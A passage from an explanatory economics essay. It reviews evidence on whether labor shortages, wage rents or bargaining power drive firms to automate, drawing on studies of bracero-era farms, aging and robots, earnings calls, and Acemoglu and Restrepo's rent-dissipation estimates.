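The effect was also larger in the kinds of work that used more labor, which is where labor-saving machines would be most valuable:

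| Type of work | Average share of a crop's labor hours | Change in patents per point of foreign labor | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harvesting | 50% | +3.1% | 2.3% to 4.0% |
| Cultivating | 26% | +0.9% | −0.1% to 1.8% |
| Working the soil | 15% | −0.5% | −2.0% to 0.9% |

Crops that relied on Mexican labor might have seen more invention anyway, so San predicted each crop's reliance on foreign labor from its distance to the Mexican border and the size of the Mexican population in its growing areas in 1940. Neither should have affected invention differently before and after 1964 except through the program. These estimates ranged from 3.0% to 4.9% more patents per point, in line with the main result. The sample has only 16 crops, and many patents never lead to a machine that farmers use. San also used the type of work involved to infer which inventions saved labor, without reading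 the patents to check.

The new machines did not leave growers better off. Farm values fell permanently in the counties that had relied most on braceros, relative to other counties in the states that had used them. If machine picking had cost every grower the same as hand picking, as in the example above, farm values would not have changed. The fall suggests that many growers had no good machine to switch to, or could switch only at considerable cost. It also fits the fact that growers had fought to keep the program.

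### Aging populations and robots

The farm studies concern sudden losses of workers, but aging reduces the supply of some workers slowly and affects manufacturing as well as farming. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2018) found in *Demographics and Automation* that industrial robots mainly replace workers aged 36 to 55. Firms therefore have a reason to buy robots when a country's middle-aged workers become scarce relative to its older ones.

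*Companies' adoption of robots is partly due to shortages in middle-aged labor* (Dizikes, 2021) reports that aging alone accounted for 35% of the variation in robot use across 60 countries and 20% of the variation in robot imports. Aging was measured as a rise in the number of workers aged 56 and over relative to those aged 21 to 55. Germany's older population accounted for 80% of the gap in robot use between Germany and the United States. The pattern also held for other automated machinery, such as numerically controlled tools, but not for computers or machine tools that a person operates. This difference matters because a country that was investing more in everything would have bought more of both kinds of equipment.

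Cause and effect are again hard to separate. Prosperous manufacturing regions may buy robots and also attract young migrants, which would hide the effect of aging, while regions where robots destroy jobs may lose their young people, which would exaggerate it. Acemoglu and Restrepo therefore used past birthrates as an instrument, meaning a variable that affects aging but should not affect robot use in any other way. Robots bought after 1993 cannot have changed the number of births several decades ago, which largely determines how many 45-year-olds a country has today. The estimates were similar to those made without the instrument. Current and future aging predicted robot use while past aging did not, which fits with firms planning ahead for an aging workforce.

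Robots can't have caused past birthrates, but the two may be linked in other ways. Countries whose birthrates fell early may also have educated their workers better or developed different industries. Acemoglu and Restrepo controlled for education and labor market institutions, and found the strongest response to aging in the industries that relied most on middle-aged workers and had the most scope for automation. They also compared about 700 local areas in the United States from 1990 to 2015 and found more firms that install robots in the areas that aged faster. These checks make it unlikely that some other national characteristic explains the whole result.

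Dizikes's article attributes automation to a labor shortage, but the study measured scarcity and contains no evidence about unfilled vacancies. Middle-aged factory workers may have been expensive because they were scarce, or partly because seniority rules or unions had raised their pay, and a country's age structure doesn't show which. Acemoglu suggests that firms' reasons for adopting robots may have affected who lost from it. Robots did more to make up for missing workers in Germany, while in the United States they displaced more people from a younger workforce, which may help explain why American workers fared worse.

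### Firms that cannot find workers

Benmelech and Zator (2021), in *Robots and Firm Investment*, used the German employment agency's survey of more than 16,000 workplaces and combined employers' reports of difficulty finding suitable workers with their actual hiring. Workplaces that had trouble hiring invested more in automation.

A booming local economy could produce this link even if scarcity had no effect, because firms with full order books struggle to hire and also have money to spend on machines. Benmelech and Zator therefore looked at exporters, whose customers are elsewhere, and the link remained. They also replaced each firm's own hiring difficulty with the scarcity of labor in its area, because one employer's poor pay or management could not explain a shortage across the area. But the survey asked about automation only in 2016 and 2017, so they could not follow firms long enough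 to see whether hiring problems usually came before automation.

Benmelech and Zator argue that German wages do not adjust freely, partly because unions and employers set them in industry-wide agreements, so a shortage of workers often leaves jobs unfilled instead of raising pay. But these agreements generally set only minimum wages, so a firm that reports a shortage may be free to offer more but prefer to automate.

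German firms that bought robots went on to employ more people, so it seems unlikely that they simply replaced workers with robots. But firms competing with them may have lost jobs. Benmelech and Zator estimate that robots reduced employment in the most exposed industries and regions by about 0.3% between 2005 and 2015.

In *Robots and Labor in the Service Sector* (2021), Karen Eggleston, Yong Suk Lee and Toshiaki Iizuka studied nursing homes in Japan, which has one of the world's oldest populations. Some of the homes had adopted robots, such as machines that help staff lift or monitor residents. Because homes with staffing problems might be more likely to buy robots, the researchers used regional differences in government subsidies to isolate the robots' effect. Homes that adopted robots employed more care workers and nurses on flexible contracts and had less difficulty retaining staff.

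However, the monthly pay of regular nurses fell. The researchers attribute this to a lighter workload, and a home that needs fewer long or unpleasant shifts would pay less for them. A critic could argue that managers used robots and flexible staff to depend less on regular nurses. The two explanations differ in whether nurses lost pay for work they no longer did or were paid less for the same work. In either case, the study shows how subsidized robots affected staffing but does not directly test whether a lack of staff led homes to buy them.

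### How much automation does scarcity explain?

Labor scarcity can cause automation. The evidence comes from farms in three periods and from modern manufacturing, and it includes cases where employers clearly would have preferred to keep their workers. Comparing places cannot show how much of all automation is due to scarcity.

The finding that aging accounts for 35% of the variation between countries does not mean that aging caused 35% of robot purchases. Suppose two countries are alike except that only one has an aging workforce. The number of robots per thousand workers rises from 1 to 8 in the aging country and from 1 to 5 in the other. Aging explains the whole difference between them, but it explains only three of the seven robots that the aging country added and none of the four that the other added. Cheaper robots or better software could have caused the increase that both countries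 share.

Robots are also a small share of firms' spending on equipment, less than 0.3% in the European and American data that Benmelech and Zator used, which end in 2016. Firms spent about €11 a year per worker on robots and €1,722 on software and data. Car manufacturers installed about 6 robots a year per thousand workers, compared with 0.24 in the economy as a whole. Benmelech and Zator found that other digital technologies had a markedly different relationship with employment and more often complemented workers, so evidence that labor shortages lead firms to adopt robots may not apply to software.

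## What reasons do firms give, and can they be believed?

Comparing places or employers cannot show why a particular firm automated, so researchers have also asked managers for their reasons and studied what executives tell investors. But managers may misjudge their own motives, and they have reason to admit to some and not others.

### The Census Bureau's survey

In its 2019 Annual Business Survey, the US Census Bureau asked more than 300,000 firms which of five technologies they had used between 2016 and 2018, and why. Firms could choose any of six reasons: to automate tasks performed by labor, to upgrade outdated processes, to improve quality or reliability, to expand the range of goods or services, to adopt standards and accreditation, or "some other reason". About 69% of the firms responded, and Acemoglu, Anderson and colleagues (2022) analyzed the answers in *Automation and the Workforce*.

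Quality was the most common choice. Depending on the technology, firms that chose it employed 68% to 80% of the workers at all firms using that technology. Automation was a common reason for using robots and AI and a less common one for the technologies that more firms had:

| Technology | Share of firms using it | Users that chose automation (weighted by employment) |
|---|---|---|
| Robotics | 2.0% | 66% |
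| Artificial intelligence | 3.2% | 54% |
| Other dedicated equipment | 19.6% | 37% |
| Specialized software | 40.2% | 32% |
| Cloud computing | 34.0% | 24% |

Weighting by employment matters because large firms were more likely to automate. Of the firms that used robots, 40% chose automation, but those firms employed 66% of the workers.

Firms chose quality more often than automation, but the gap is less informative than it seems because most firms that chose automation also chose quality and upgrading. To remove the overlap, Acemoglu and colleagues counted the firms that wanted better or more modern processes but neither automation nor new products. For robots, AI and dedicated equipment, this group was smaller than the group that chose automation.

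The survey cannot show whether firms automate to fill labor shortages or to gain bargaining power, because "automate tasks performed by labor" describes what a firm did but not why. A warehouse that could not find packers and one that wanted to escape a union contract would both choose that answer. None of the six reasons concerns hiring, wages or disputes with workers. Worker shortages come up only in a separate question about obstacles, where users of AI and robots named a lack of skilled people as an important obstacle to automation.

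Acemoglu and colleagues also found that firms using these technologies had paid higher wages in 2015 than firms of similar size and age in the same industry. High wages may have given these firms a reason to automate, but earlier automation may instead have left them with better-paid staff, or they may have had more skilled workers, who made new technology easier to adopt.

### What executives tell investors

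Executives of publicly traded companies discuss results and answer analysts' questions in quarterly earnings calls. In *Can Earnings Calls Be Used to Gauge Labor Market Tightness?* (Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, 2024), Dueholm, Kalyani and Ozkan searched 171,208 transcripts from 2002 to early 2024 for phrases about labor problems. "Labor costs" came up in 22,911 calls and "labor shortages" in 4,684. Executives complained more when workers were harder to find, as measured by vacancies per unemployed worker (a correlation of 0.84). In late 2021 such phrases were five times as frequent as before the pandemic.

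The three economists also noticed that executives often brought up labor problems when explaining low profits or justifying higher prices. An executive with poor results has an obvious reason to blame the labor market.

In a companion article, *Does Worker Scarcity Spur Investment, Automation and Productivity?* (St. Louis Fed, 2024), the same team concluded that hiring difficulties and higher wages had prompted some firms to automate. According to a summary by ITIF, a technology policy think tank, firms that mentioned labor shortages were more likely to also mention automation, and shortages were associated with higher investment.

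Kalyani and Ozkan (2025), in *Theory Meets Textual Analysis*, found that a simple count of all labor talk does not track the state of the labor market, presumably because executives discuss layoffs in recessions and hiring in booms. To build a more careful measure, they sorted the talk into eight topics and weighted each by how strongly it went with a rise in the share of revenue a firm spent on materials. They reasoned that a firm facing more expensive labor should spend relatively more on other inputs.

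When this measure of labor cost pressure rose by one percentage point, firms spent 2.6% more on capital over the following year. The increase was 4.2% in industries with the most routine manual work and 2.2% in those with the least. The gap looks like automation, since routine manual work is the easiest for machines to take over. The 2.2% is harder to interpret because those firms had little such work to automate. Some may have been growing, and therefore hiring and buying equipment at the same time.

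### A shortage, or a wage the firm will not pay

Iacoviello (2026) points out in *Discussion of "Theory Meets Textual Analysis"* that the database of company accounts Kalyani and Ozkan used contains no direct wage data. This makes it hard to check whether a firm that complained about labor had offered more pay.

Harford, He and Qiu (2026), in *Firm-Level Labor Shortage Exposure*, trained a language model to recognize sentences about labor shortages, including those that never use the phrase, and applied it to 119,004 calls by 4,261 American firms from 2005 to 2021. The complaints were credible, because they became more common after the immigration policy changes of 2017 and the federal supplement to unemployment benefits in 2020, and staff costs per employee later grew faster at the firms that made them. Like the German employers who reported trouble hiring, these firms invested more. They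 also took out more patents on production processes and hired more AI specialists.

Firms with more power to set wages raised pay less and relied more on new production processes. Those short of finance raised pay more and invested less in labor-saving technology. This suggests that many firms reporting a shortage could have offered higher pay but preferred to buy machines if they had the money, like the employer in the first section who bought one to avoid raising everyone's pay. Critics of the American trucking industry argue that its reported driver shortage is also due to low pay.

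Executives sometimes mention both higher pay and automation as remedies for labor shortages. During the pandemic, the chief executive of Chewy, an online pet supplies retailer, told investors that higher wages and short-term incentives had partly overcome staffing problems at its warehouses. Quartz reported this alongside statements from several other chief executives that they were using more automation to offset staffing problems.

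A claim of shortage deserves more weight when making it can hurt the speaker. Harford and colleagues found that share prices fell around calls in which firms discussed shortages. Moving from the 25th to the 75th percentile in the amount of such talk was associated with a stock return 0.55 percentage points lower over the next year. Executives therefore have some reason not to invent shortages when they talk to investors.

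Firms have the opposite incentives when they speak to workers and the public. A shortage is a convenient reason to give because it implies that the machines take nobody's job. An employer who said it was automating to weaken workers' bargaining power would risk a strike. In the United States, an employer who replaces workers to punish them for organizing also breaks labor law. So the fact that firms almost never cite bargaining power is not evidence that it never motivates them.

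Investors hear more about costs. In early 2024, Morgan Stanley's analysts found that executives were discussing cost-cutting on earnings calls more than ever, and that many of the same firms were discussing investment in AI (Sagan, 2024, *'Operational efficiency,' AI investments are hottest topics this earnings season*). This does not make shortages a pretext, since investors naturally ask about costs, but a firm's announcement to its staff and its remarks to shareholders may each give only part of its reasons.

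Executives on more recent calls are no more specific about workers. The St. Louis Fed's *AI and Productivity* (2026) covers about 490,000 calls from 2000 to 2025. By the end of 2025, roughly 15% of executives' sentences about productivity also mentioned AI. Of the sentences that mentioned both, about 95% referred to future gains and 95% described productivity as rising. Productivity rises when the same staff produce more and also when fewer staff produce the same amount, so these statements reveal little about what executives plan for their workers.

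### Quality, consistency and control

Firms most often say they automate to improve quality, which fits neither account. Dixon, Hong and Wu tested this explanation in *The Employment Consequences of Robots* (2020) without asking firms about robots. They used Canadian customs records to identify firms that had imported robots, and matched them to a compulsory government survey in which employers rated the importance of various goals to their business strategy. Investment in robots was associated with a higher rating for improving quality, but not significantly with the rating for reducing labor costs.

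With this method, employers aren't tempted to give a respectable reason for buying a robot, but the evidence is thin. Only 48 of the roughly 4,000 workplaces had adopted robots, so the researchers could easily have missed a link with labor costs. They also compared each workplace with itself over time, so the result would not reflect an employer who had always rated labor costs as crucial and then bought robots to cut them.

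Automating to improve quality can still affect workers. Employment rose at the Canadian firms that bought robots, but they employed fewer managers and workers with mid-level skills. Dixon and colleagues argue that robots make output more consistent partly because they don't tire or hold back effort to manipulate production quotas, so managers have less need to monitor people. An employer who buys a robot for consistency also gains control over the pace of work.

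Engineers in the American machine tool industry were unusually open about how automation affected control of the work. After the Second World War, General Electric developed two ways to automate the machines that cut metal parts. In record-playback, a machinist made a part by hand while the machine recorded the movements, and the machine then repeated them. In numerical control, programmers wrote the instructions away from the shop floor. Customers showed little interest in record-playback. An engineer who had worked on both systems later told an interviewer that record-playback left the machinist in charge of speed and output, while numerical control put management in charge. There were also other reasons to favor numerical control, since the US Air Force subsidized it and needed complex aircraft parts that record-playback could not make.

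The economist Michael Piore heard something similar from plant engineers in the 1960s. While researching his thesis on how automation affected the skills that factory jobs required, he ended up using open-ended interviews, which let engineers give reasons that nobody had listed for them. In his *The Impact of the Labor Market upon the Design and Selection* (1968), engineers admit that they distrust hourly workers and choose machines when they have the discretion. One said he would mechanize even if a close cost comparison favored labor.

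These engineers preferred machines because they expected people to be more trouble, not because they were short of workers or trying to lower wages. Such a preference determines whether a firm automates only when the costs are close, but it can then lead the firm to automate even though workers would cost less. The interviews are nearly sixty years old and concern manufacturing plants, so they are weak evidence of how common the attitude is today.

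### Cheaper machines and tax rules

As the warehouse example showed, a fall in the price of machines can lead firms to automate when nothing about their workers has changed. Dixon and colleagues used this effect in one of their tests, predicting each industry's robot investment from the falling price of robots in Canada and the share of its workers who, in 1995, had jobs requiring manual dexterity and little verbal skill.

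Firms in the Census Bureau's survey could not name a lower price for the technology as a reason for adopting it, but they named high costs as one of the main obstacles. According to Acemoglu and colleagues, integrating an industrial robot into a factory can add up to four times the cost of the equipment. If a robot costs $50,000 and integration costs $200,000, halving the robot's price reduces the total by only 10%.

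Taxes also affect whether a machine is cheaper than a worker. American employers pay a payroll tax of 7.65% on top of most wages, and the federal government has no equivalent tax on machines. A worker paid $25 an hour costs the firm $26.91. Replacing that worker with a machine that costs $26 an hour saves the firm 91 cents an hour, even though the resources the machine uses are worth $1 more than the worker's wage.

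Tax deduction rules matter too. A firm deducts wages from taxable profit in the year it pays them, but normally deducts the cost of a machine over several years. If it can deduct a $100,000 machine at once, it saves $21,000 at the corporate tax rate of 21%. If it deducts $20,000 a year for five years, starting now, the saving is worth only about $18,400 today at an interest rate of 7%. The immediate deduction is like a 2.6% discount on the machine.

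Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that the effective tax rate on labor was between 25.5% and 33.5%, while the rate on equipment and software was about 10% in the 2010s and 5% after the 2017 tax law. They concluded that the tax system encourages firms to automate too much. The 2017 law let firms deduct the full cost of equipment immediately, but only for a limited time, and the allowance began to shrink in 2023. In July 2025 Congress permanently restored the full deduction for equipment acquired after January 19 of that year.

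Firms that pay less tax on equipment do not necessarily replace workers with it. Curtis, Garrett and colleagues studied earlier versions of the deduction in American manufacturing in *Capital Investment and Labor Demand* (2021). The plants that benefited most invested more and employed more people, although wages did not rise. Cheaper equipment lowered their costs, so they expanded. The deduction also covers equipment that needs an operator, such as an ordinary truck.

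## Do firms automate the jobs that pay more than the next-best job?

To tell whether the workers a firm replaced were earning rents, one has to compare their pay with what they could have earned elsewhere. The firm's machine purchases and stated reasons for automating can't show this. Acemoglu and Restrepo made this comparison for the United States from 1980 to 2016 in their study of rent dissipation, published in the *Quarterly Journal of Economics* in May 2026. They estimate that automation removed jobs that paid about 35% more than the workers' alternatives, and that this loss cancelled most of the productivity gain.

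### When automation is wasteful

Their model adds rents to the task model, in which a firm gives each task to workers or to a machine, whichever costs less. Each demographic group has a base wage, which its members earn in jobs without rents. Other jobs pay the base wage times a markup. If the base wage is $20, a job with a markup of 1.3 pays $26, including a $6 rent. Everyone in the group would prefer the $26 job, but there are too few of these jobs, so some people who could do one work for $20.

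Let w be the base wage, m the markup on the task, a the amount of work a person does in an hour, and k the cost of having a machine do one unit of that work. The firm automates when

k < (w × m) ÷ a

To see whether this is wasteful, imagine giving one unit of the work back to a person. Society saves k, but 1/a of an hour of labor has to come from other jobs. Employers in those jobs hire until the last hour adds only as much to output as it costs in wages, so the lost output equals the wages paid for that time. If the time comes evenly from all the jobs the group still does, and M is the average markup in those jobs, the loss is (w × M) ÷ a. Giving the work back raises total output if this loss is smaller than k. Automation is therefore wasteful when

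(w × M) ÷ a < k < (w × m) ÷ a

This means the machine costs less than the wage but more than the next-best job pays. In the opening example, the machine cost $24, the wage was $26, and the next-best job paid $20.

The next-best wage is an average here because some displaced workers find another job that pays a rent. If the base wage is $18 and the group's average is $20, a $19 machine is not wasteful, even though some of the workers it replaces end up earning $18. Waste can arise only if some jobs pay the same workers more than others do, so high pay alone is not enough. If every job open to the group paid the same markup, m and M would be equal and no machine's cost could fall between them.

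In the model, the economy loses when high-rent jobs, those that pay more than a worker's next-best job, disappear. An employer who has to pay $26 an hour stops hiring when another hour of work would add less than $26, while people who would take the job add only $20 an hour elsewhere. Moving one of them into the $26 job would add $6 an hour to output. There are therefore too few high-rent jobs even before automation removes some of them. Other kinds of technical progress don't have this direct effect, because a better copying machine, or a tool that speeds up work people still do, doesn't push anyone out of a high-rent job.

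### Why high-rent jobs go first

Firms in the model automate high-rent jobs more often even if machines are no better suited to them. Suppose members of one group do 900 jobs equally well, and 300 of the jobs pay $20 an hour, 300 pay $24 and 300 pay $28. New machines can do all 900, and at each pay level they cost $18 an hour for a third of the jobs, $22 for another third and $26 for the rest.

| Hourly pay | Jobs | Jobs the firm automates | Jobs left |
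|---|---|---|---|
| $20 | 300 | 100 | 200 |
| $24 | 300 | 200 | 100 |
| $28 | 300 | 300 | 0 |

The automated jobs paid $25.33 on average, against $24 for all 900, and none of the $28 jobs survives.

This changes pay unevenly within a group. Workers near the bottom earn no rents, so their pay changes only as much as the base wage does. Higher up, pay falls further because firms have automated many of the better jobs. At the very top, pay may again fall only as much as the base wage, if machines can't do some of the best-paid jobs. On a graph with workers ranked by pay, the change is U-shaped. In this case, automation narrows pay gaps within the groups it hurts, whereas economists more often expect new technology to widen gaps both between groups and among similar workers.

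Firms may also have automated certain jobs because machines were technically suited to them. Advances in robotics in the 1980s and 1990s made it possible to automate welding and painting. If those jobs happened to pay rents, automation would have removed the rents even if firms had ignored wages. Acemoglu and Restrepo's condition for waste would still apply, because it depends on which jobs disappeared, not why. But the disappearance of high-rent jobs does not by itself prove that firms chose them for their wages.

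Comparing industries provides limited evidence. Among the 49 that Acemoglu and Restrepo studied, labor's share of income fell more between 1987 and 2016 in those that had paid similar workers more in 1980. If the share fell by 10% in one industry, it typically fell by about 15.6% in an industry that had paid 10% more. The link also holds within manufacturing, but it is weaker there when they measure rents (pay above what workers would earn in their next-best job) by quit rates. They also cite a 1997 study by Doms, Dunne and Troske, which found that plants with higher wages later adopted more automation, but they note that rents may not be the reason.

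### Measuring what automation removed

Acemoglu and Restrepo divided American workers into 500 groups by education, gender, age, race or ethnicity, and whether they were born in the United States. They compared each group's wages in 1980 with those in 2015–2017.

No survey records how many of a group's tasks machines have taken over, so researchers estimated it. For each industry, they calculated how much of the fall in labor's share of income was associated with greater use of robots, specialized software and dedicated machinery. They assumed that firms automated only routine work, and at the same rate for everyone within an industry, which let them assign the losses to the groups that had done most of the routine work. By this estimate, workers in the middle and lower middle of the pay scale lost 15% to 20% of their tasks, and people with postgraduate degrees lost few.

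The measure is less reliable for this question because labor's share of income also falls when workers lose bargaining power and take pay cuts, even without automation. Counting only the part of the decline associated with robots, software and machinery reduces the problem, but it could remain if the industries that bought the most equipment were also those where unions were weakening.

Groups that lost 10 percentage points more of their tasks had wage declines of about 20% relative to other groups, after adjustments for education, gender and changes in the mix of industries. Within groups, pay changes had the predicted U shape. With adjustment only for the mix of industries, losing 10 points of tasks was associated with a wage fall of about 16% for workers in the lower part of their group and 25% to 30% for those between the 70th and 90th percentiles. The larger falls extended to about the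 95th percentile, but at the 99th the fall was about as small as at the bottom.

The U shape gives a first estimate of the rents. After all the adjustments, pay at the 30th percentile fell by 15.3% for a group that lost 10 percentage points of its tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo treat as the change in the base wage. Average pay fell by a further 3.7%, which they attribute to lost rents. If losing a tenth of its jobs lowers a group's average pay by 3.7% through lost rents, those jobs must have paid about 37% more than the rest.

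This estimate depends on where the base wage is set. With the 20th percentile as the base, it falls from 37% to 19% and is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero. With the 40th, it rises to 41%. The 19% comes from a demanding test that also adjusts for each group's share of manufacturing jobs, which removes part of the loss the study is meant to explain. Without that adjustment, the 20th percentile gives 42%.

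### Pay gaps, job losses and quits

Because the U shape could have other causes, Acemoglu and Restrepo also looked directly at the jobs that people left. They used three stand-ins to estimate a fixed rent for each kind of job, then checked whether the groups most exposed to automation had moved from jobs with high rents to jobs with low ones.

Pay gaps are the simplest measure of rents, the pay workers get above what they could earn in their next-best job. If an industry pays machine operators 20% more than other industries pay people of the same age, education, gender and background, the extra 20% may be a rent. The industry may also hire more capable people, in ways that a census does not record.

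Comparing the same person's pay before and after losing a job avoids that difficulty. Acemoglu and Restrepo used survey answers from 37,355 people who had lost a job they had held for at least a year and had since found another. If a worker's pay falls from $26 to $20, the extra $6 was not pay for general ability, since the next employer would have paid for that too. These answers leave out people who had not found work, whose losses may have been larger.

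Quit rates are an inverse measure of rents, meaning that low quit rates suggest high rents. If a job pays extra only because it is dangerous, it is no more attractive overall than the alternatives, and people should leave it about as often as any other. Quit rates therefore help distinguish rents from pay for bad conditions, which pay gaps and pay losses do not. (The same reasoning suggests that long-haul truck drivers, who change employers often, earn little rent.)

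Quit rates tended to be lower where pay gaps were larger (a correlation of −0.72) and where displaced workers had lost more pay (−0.54). For each job lost to automation, workers moved to jobs where the monthly rate of switching employers was about 1.5 percentage points higher. A rate one point lower went with pay about 19% higher, which implies that the lost jobs paid about 28% more than the new ones. The same calculation using quits into unemployment gives 45%. Both conversions rely on pay gaps, so the quit rates are better evidence that the lost jobs paid rents than of how large the rents were.

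To adjust for working conditions, Acemoglu and Restrepo used a 1977 survey that asked workers about hours, comfort, and security, and whether they would take a pay cut for better conditions.

| How they measured the rent | Extra pay in the automated jobs | After adjusting for job quality |
|---|---|---|
| Pay losses above the 30th percentile | 37% | 28% |
| Industry and occupation pay gaps | 39% | 37% |
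| Pay losses after displacement | 20% | 19% |
| Moves to another employer | 28% | not needed |
| Quits into unemployment | 45% | not needed |

Acemoglu and Restrepo use 35% as their central figure. The estimates all imply substantial rents, but they differ in size and each is uncertain. For example, the 95% confidence interval for the 37% estimate in the first row runs from about 15% to 59%.

### What the lost rents did to inequality

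The model divides the change in a group's average pay into three parts. Leaving aside competition between groups,

change in pay = g/λ − d/λ − r × d

where g is the growth in output that automation causes, d is the share of the group's work that machines take over, r is the extra pay in the lost jobs, and λ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, which Acemoglu and Restrepo set at 0.5. They estimate that automation raised output by 14.4%, which on its own raises everyone's pay by 28.8%. A group that lost 15% of its work then loses 30% through lower demand for its labor, and another 5% or so in rents, leaving its pay about 6% lower.

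Displaced workers also compete for other groups' jobs, which spreads about 60% of the loss from lower demand across the rest of the workforce. Lost rents do not spread this way. A former machine operator who takes a warehouse job may push down warehouse wages, but the operator alone bears the loss of the premium the old job paid.

Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that automation accounts for 52% of the rise in wage inequality between groups from 1980 to 2016. Lower demand for some groups' labor explains 42 percentage points and lost rents explain the other 10. In *Study*, an MIT News article about the research, Dizikes (2026) attributes about a fifth of the overall growth in inequality to lost rents, but they explain about a fifth of only the part that automation caused.

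The totals changed between versions. Acemoglu and Restrepo presented slides in July 2023 that attributed 60% of the changes in the wage structure to automation and 16% to rent dissipation. Their earlier model without rents attributed 50% to automation, about the same as the final 52%. The rise in inequality between groups therefore fits either model about equally well, and the case for rents depends on the pattern within groups and the evidence about lost jobs.

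The model explains falling pay better when it includes lost rents. Real wages of men without a college degree fell by 6.5% over the period. The model predicts a fall of 2.4% without lost rents and 8% with them. It does worse for women without a degree, whose real wages rose by 10.6%. The model predicts that automation reduced their pay by 2.2%, so something else must have raised it.

### What they did to productivity

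Acemoglu and Restrepo estimate that the cost savings from automation alone would have raised American productivity by 3% over the 36 years. Moving workers from high-rent jobs to jobs where they produced less offset 2.7 points of that, leaving a gain of 0.3%. Actual productivity rose by at least 30%, so on these estimates almost all of the growth came from other technologies. GDP grew much more than productivity in the model, but most of the additional output was equipment, and consumption rose by less than 0.5%.

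The table uses a single job to show how lost rents can offset much of the saving from automation. The worker's next-best job pays $20, and the machine costs 30% less than the worker, the saving that Acemoglu and Restrepo assume. The last column gives their estimate for the whole economy at each level of rents.

| Rent in the automated job | Wage | Machine | Firm saves | Worker loses | Effect on US productivity |
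|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | $24 | $16.80 | $7.20 | $4 | +1.3% |
| 35% | $27 | $18.90 | $8.10 | $7 | +0.3% |
| 50% | $30 | $21.00 | $9.00 | $10 | −0.5% |

At a rent of 35%, the worker's loss equals 86% of the firm's saving, close to the 90% at the top of the range that Acemoglu and Restrepo report for the economy. The bottom of their range, 60%, assumes a rent of 20%. A rent of 50%, only slightly above the highest estimate from quit rates, would mean that automation reduced productivity.

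The result depends just as much on the 30% saving, which has thinner evidence behind it. The estimate comes from industrial robots in manufacturing, and Acemoglu and Restrepo apply it to every industry because they lack figures for other technologies. Yet robots were less than 0.3% of firms' equipment spending in Benmelech and Zator's data. If software typically halved the cost of a $27 worker's job, the firm would save $13.50 and the worker would still lose $7, so lost rents would offset about half of the gain. If it saved only 20%, the worker would lose more than the firm saved. The evidence that automation removed rents is therefore stronger than the evidence that it did little for productivity.

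### Why firms don't cut the wage instead

The waste would disappear if workers and firms bargained efficiently, as with the union that settled for $23 an hour. Acemoglu and Restrepo assume rents are fixed, which can happen even without a union contract or a licensing rule. In one version of the model, employers pay extra because they cannot watch everyone. Suppose workers who slack off can earn 20% of the base wage on the side. If the employer catches half of them, the job has to pay 1.2 times the base wage to keep workers honest, or $24 when the base wage is $20. If the employer catches only a quarter, it has to pay 1.6 times, or $32. The employer gains nothing by threatening staff with a machine and cutting their pay, because they would then slack off. Buying the machine removes both the premium and the need to supervise.

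Acemoglu and Restrepo also have some evidence that employers did not mainly cut the pay of people who kept their jobs. Their estimate from the U shape covers all lost rents, including those pay cuts, while their estimates from pay gaps, displacement and quits cover only what people lost by moving to different jobs. If employers had mainly cut pay, the first estimate would be much larger than the others, and it is not. But the others range from 20% to 45%, which is too wide to rule out pay cuts at some firms. Testing whether a threat to automate lowers pay where no machines are installed would require a different kind of evidence.

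### Skill, hardship and the 1980s

High pay can also compensate for hard or dangerous work. If a foundry job pays $26 because of the heat, and the worker would be equally content with an easier job at $20, the worker loses nothing when a $24 machine takes over, and society gains $2. Acemoglu and Restrepo accept that a planner would automate such a job. Adjusting for job quality reduced their estimates only slightly, but the 1977 survey was too small to compare occupations within an industry, so the adjustment could not separate a furnace operator from a clerk at the same steel company. Quit rates are better evidence on whether high pay compensates for bad working conditions.

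Skill that is useful in only one kind of job is harder to rule out as an explanation for high wages. An experienced typesetter may earn a high wage, seldom quit, and take a large pay cut after losing the job, as a worker earning a rent would. Part of that wage may be a return on years of training. If so, a machine that does the job spares future workers that training, a benefit that the calculation of waste leaves out. Low quit rates can also mean that workers lack other job options, as under an employer with monopsony power, and such workers may earn no rent.

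When Acemoglu and Restrepo split the period in two, the U shape shows clear losses of rents from 1980 to 1990 and almost none from 1990 to 2016. The other measures show losses in both periods, with about 60% of the losses in the 1980s. They suggest that firms automated the jobs with the highest rents first and then ran out of them, though they call the evidence only suggestive.

Other forces also eliminated well-paid jobs in those years. Acemoglu and Restrepo cite Borjas and Ramey, who estimated that foreign trade increased the pay advantage of college graduates between 1976 and 1990, and that lost rents accounted for 15% to 33% of the effect. Bound and Johnson estimated that the loss of rents from all causes explained 10% to 20% of the changes in pay between groups from 1979 to 1988. Acemoglu and Restrepo call these estimates comparable to their own, but their estimate attributes a similar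 share to automation alone, over a longer period. Stansbury and Summers also found that workers' rents had declined, but did not examine the role of automation. The U shape remains when Acemoglu and Restrepo adjust for the decline of unions in each industry, so weaker unions are unlikely to explain the whole pattern.

### Cutting costs without trying to weaken anyone

In the model, firms automate whenever the machine is cheaper, whatever the reason for the wage, so an employer need not want workers to have less bargaining power. The paper describes automation as "partially motivated by a desire to dissipate rents", and the headline of the MIT News article says that firms often use automation "to control certain workers' wages". Both claims go further than the evidence, which covers wages, quits and job losses but not managers' motives. Acemoglu gave Dizikes a simpler explanation, that automation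 becomes more attractive the higher a worker's wage is.

Managers who care only about costs can still do the damage that critics describe. Acemoglu told Dizikes that many managers might be happy to see productivity fall by 1% if profits rose. A manager who buys the $24 machine in the opening example raises profits while lowering productivity, perhaps without noticing the loss.

The estimates support the critics' claim that automation took rents from workers, mostly in the 1980s, but they cannot show that the money went to owners, as the critics also claim. The model assumes perfect competition, so firms pass every saving on to customers in lower prices. In reality, a firm with few competitors might keep much of the savings.

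## Can the threat of automation lower pay where no machine is installed?

In theory it can, because a firm that could buy a machine has less to lose if pay talks fail. The evidence that it does is weaker. Economists have found signs of the effect in American occupations, the American business cycle and German factories, but in each case something other than the threat could explain part of the result.

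### The machine as a fallback or as a limit

Suppose a worker brings in $40 an hour for a firm and could earn $20 in the next-best job. If the firm earns nothing from an empty post, the two sides have $20 to divide. They split it equally, so the wage is $30. Then a machine becomes available that can do the same work for $24 an hour, which would leave the firm with $16. The machine's effect on the wage depends on what happens while the two sides disagree.

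The machine is the firm's fallback if the firm can run it during the talks, or if there is a constant risk that the talks will collapse and the firm will buy it. The firm will not accept less than $16 and the worker will not accept less than $20, which leaves $4 of the $40 to divide. They split it evenly, so the wage is $22.

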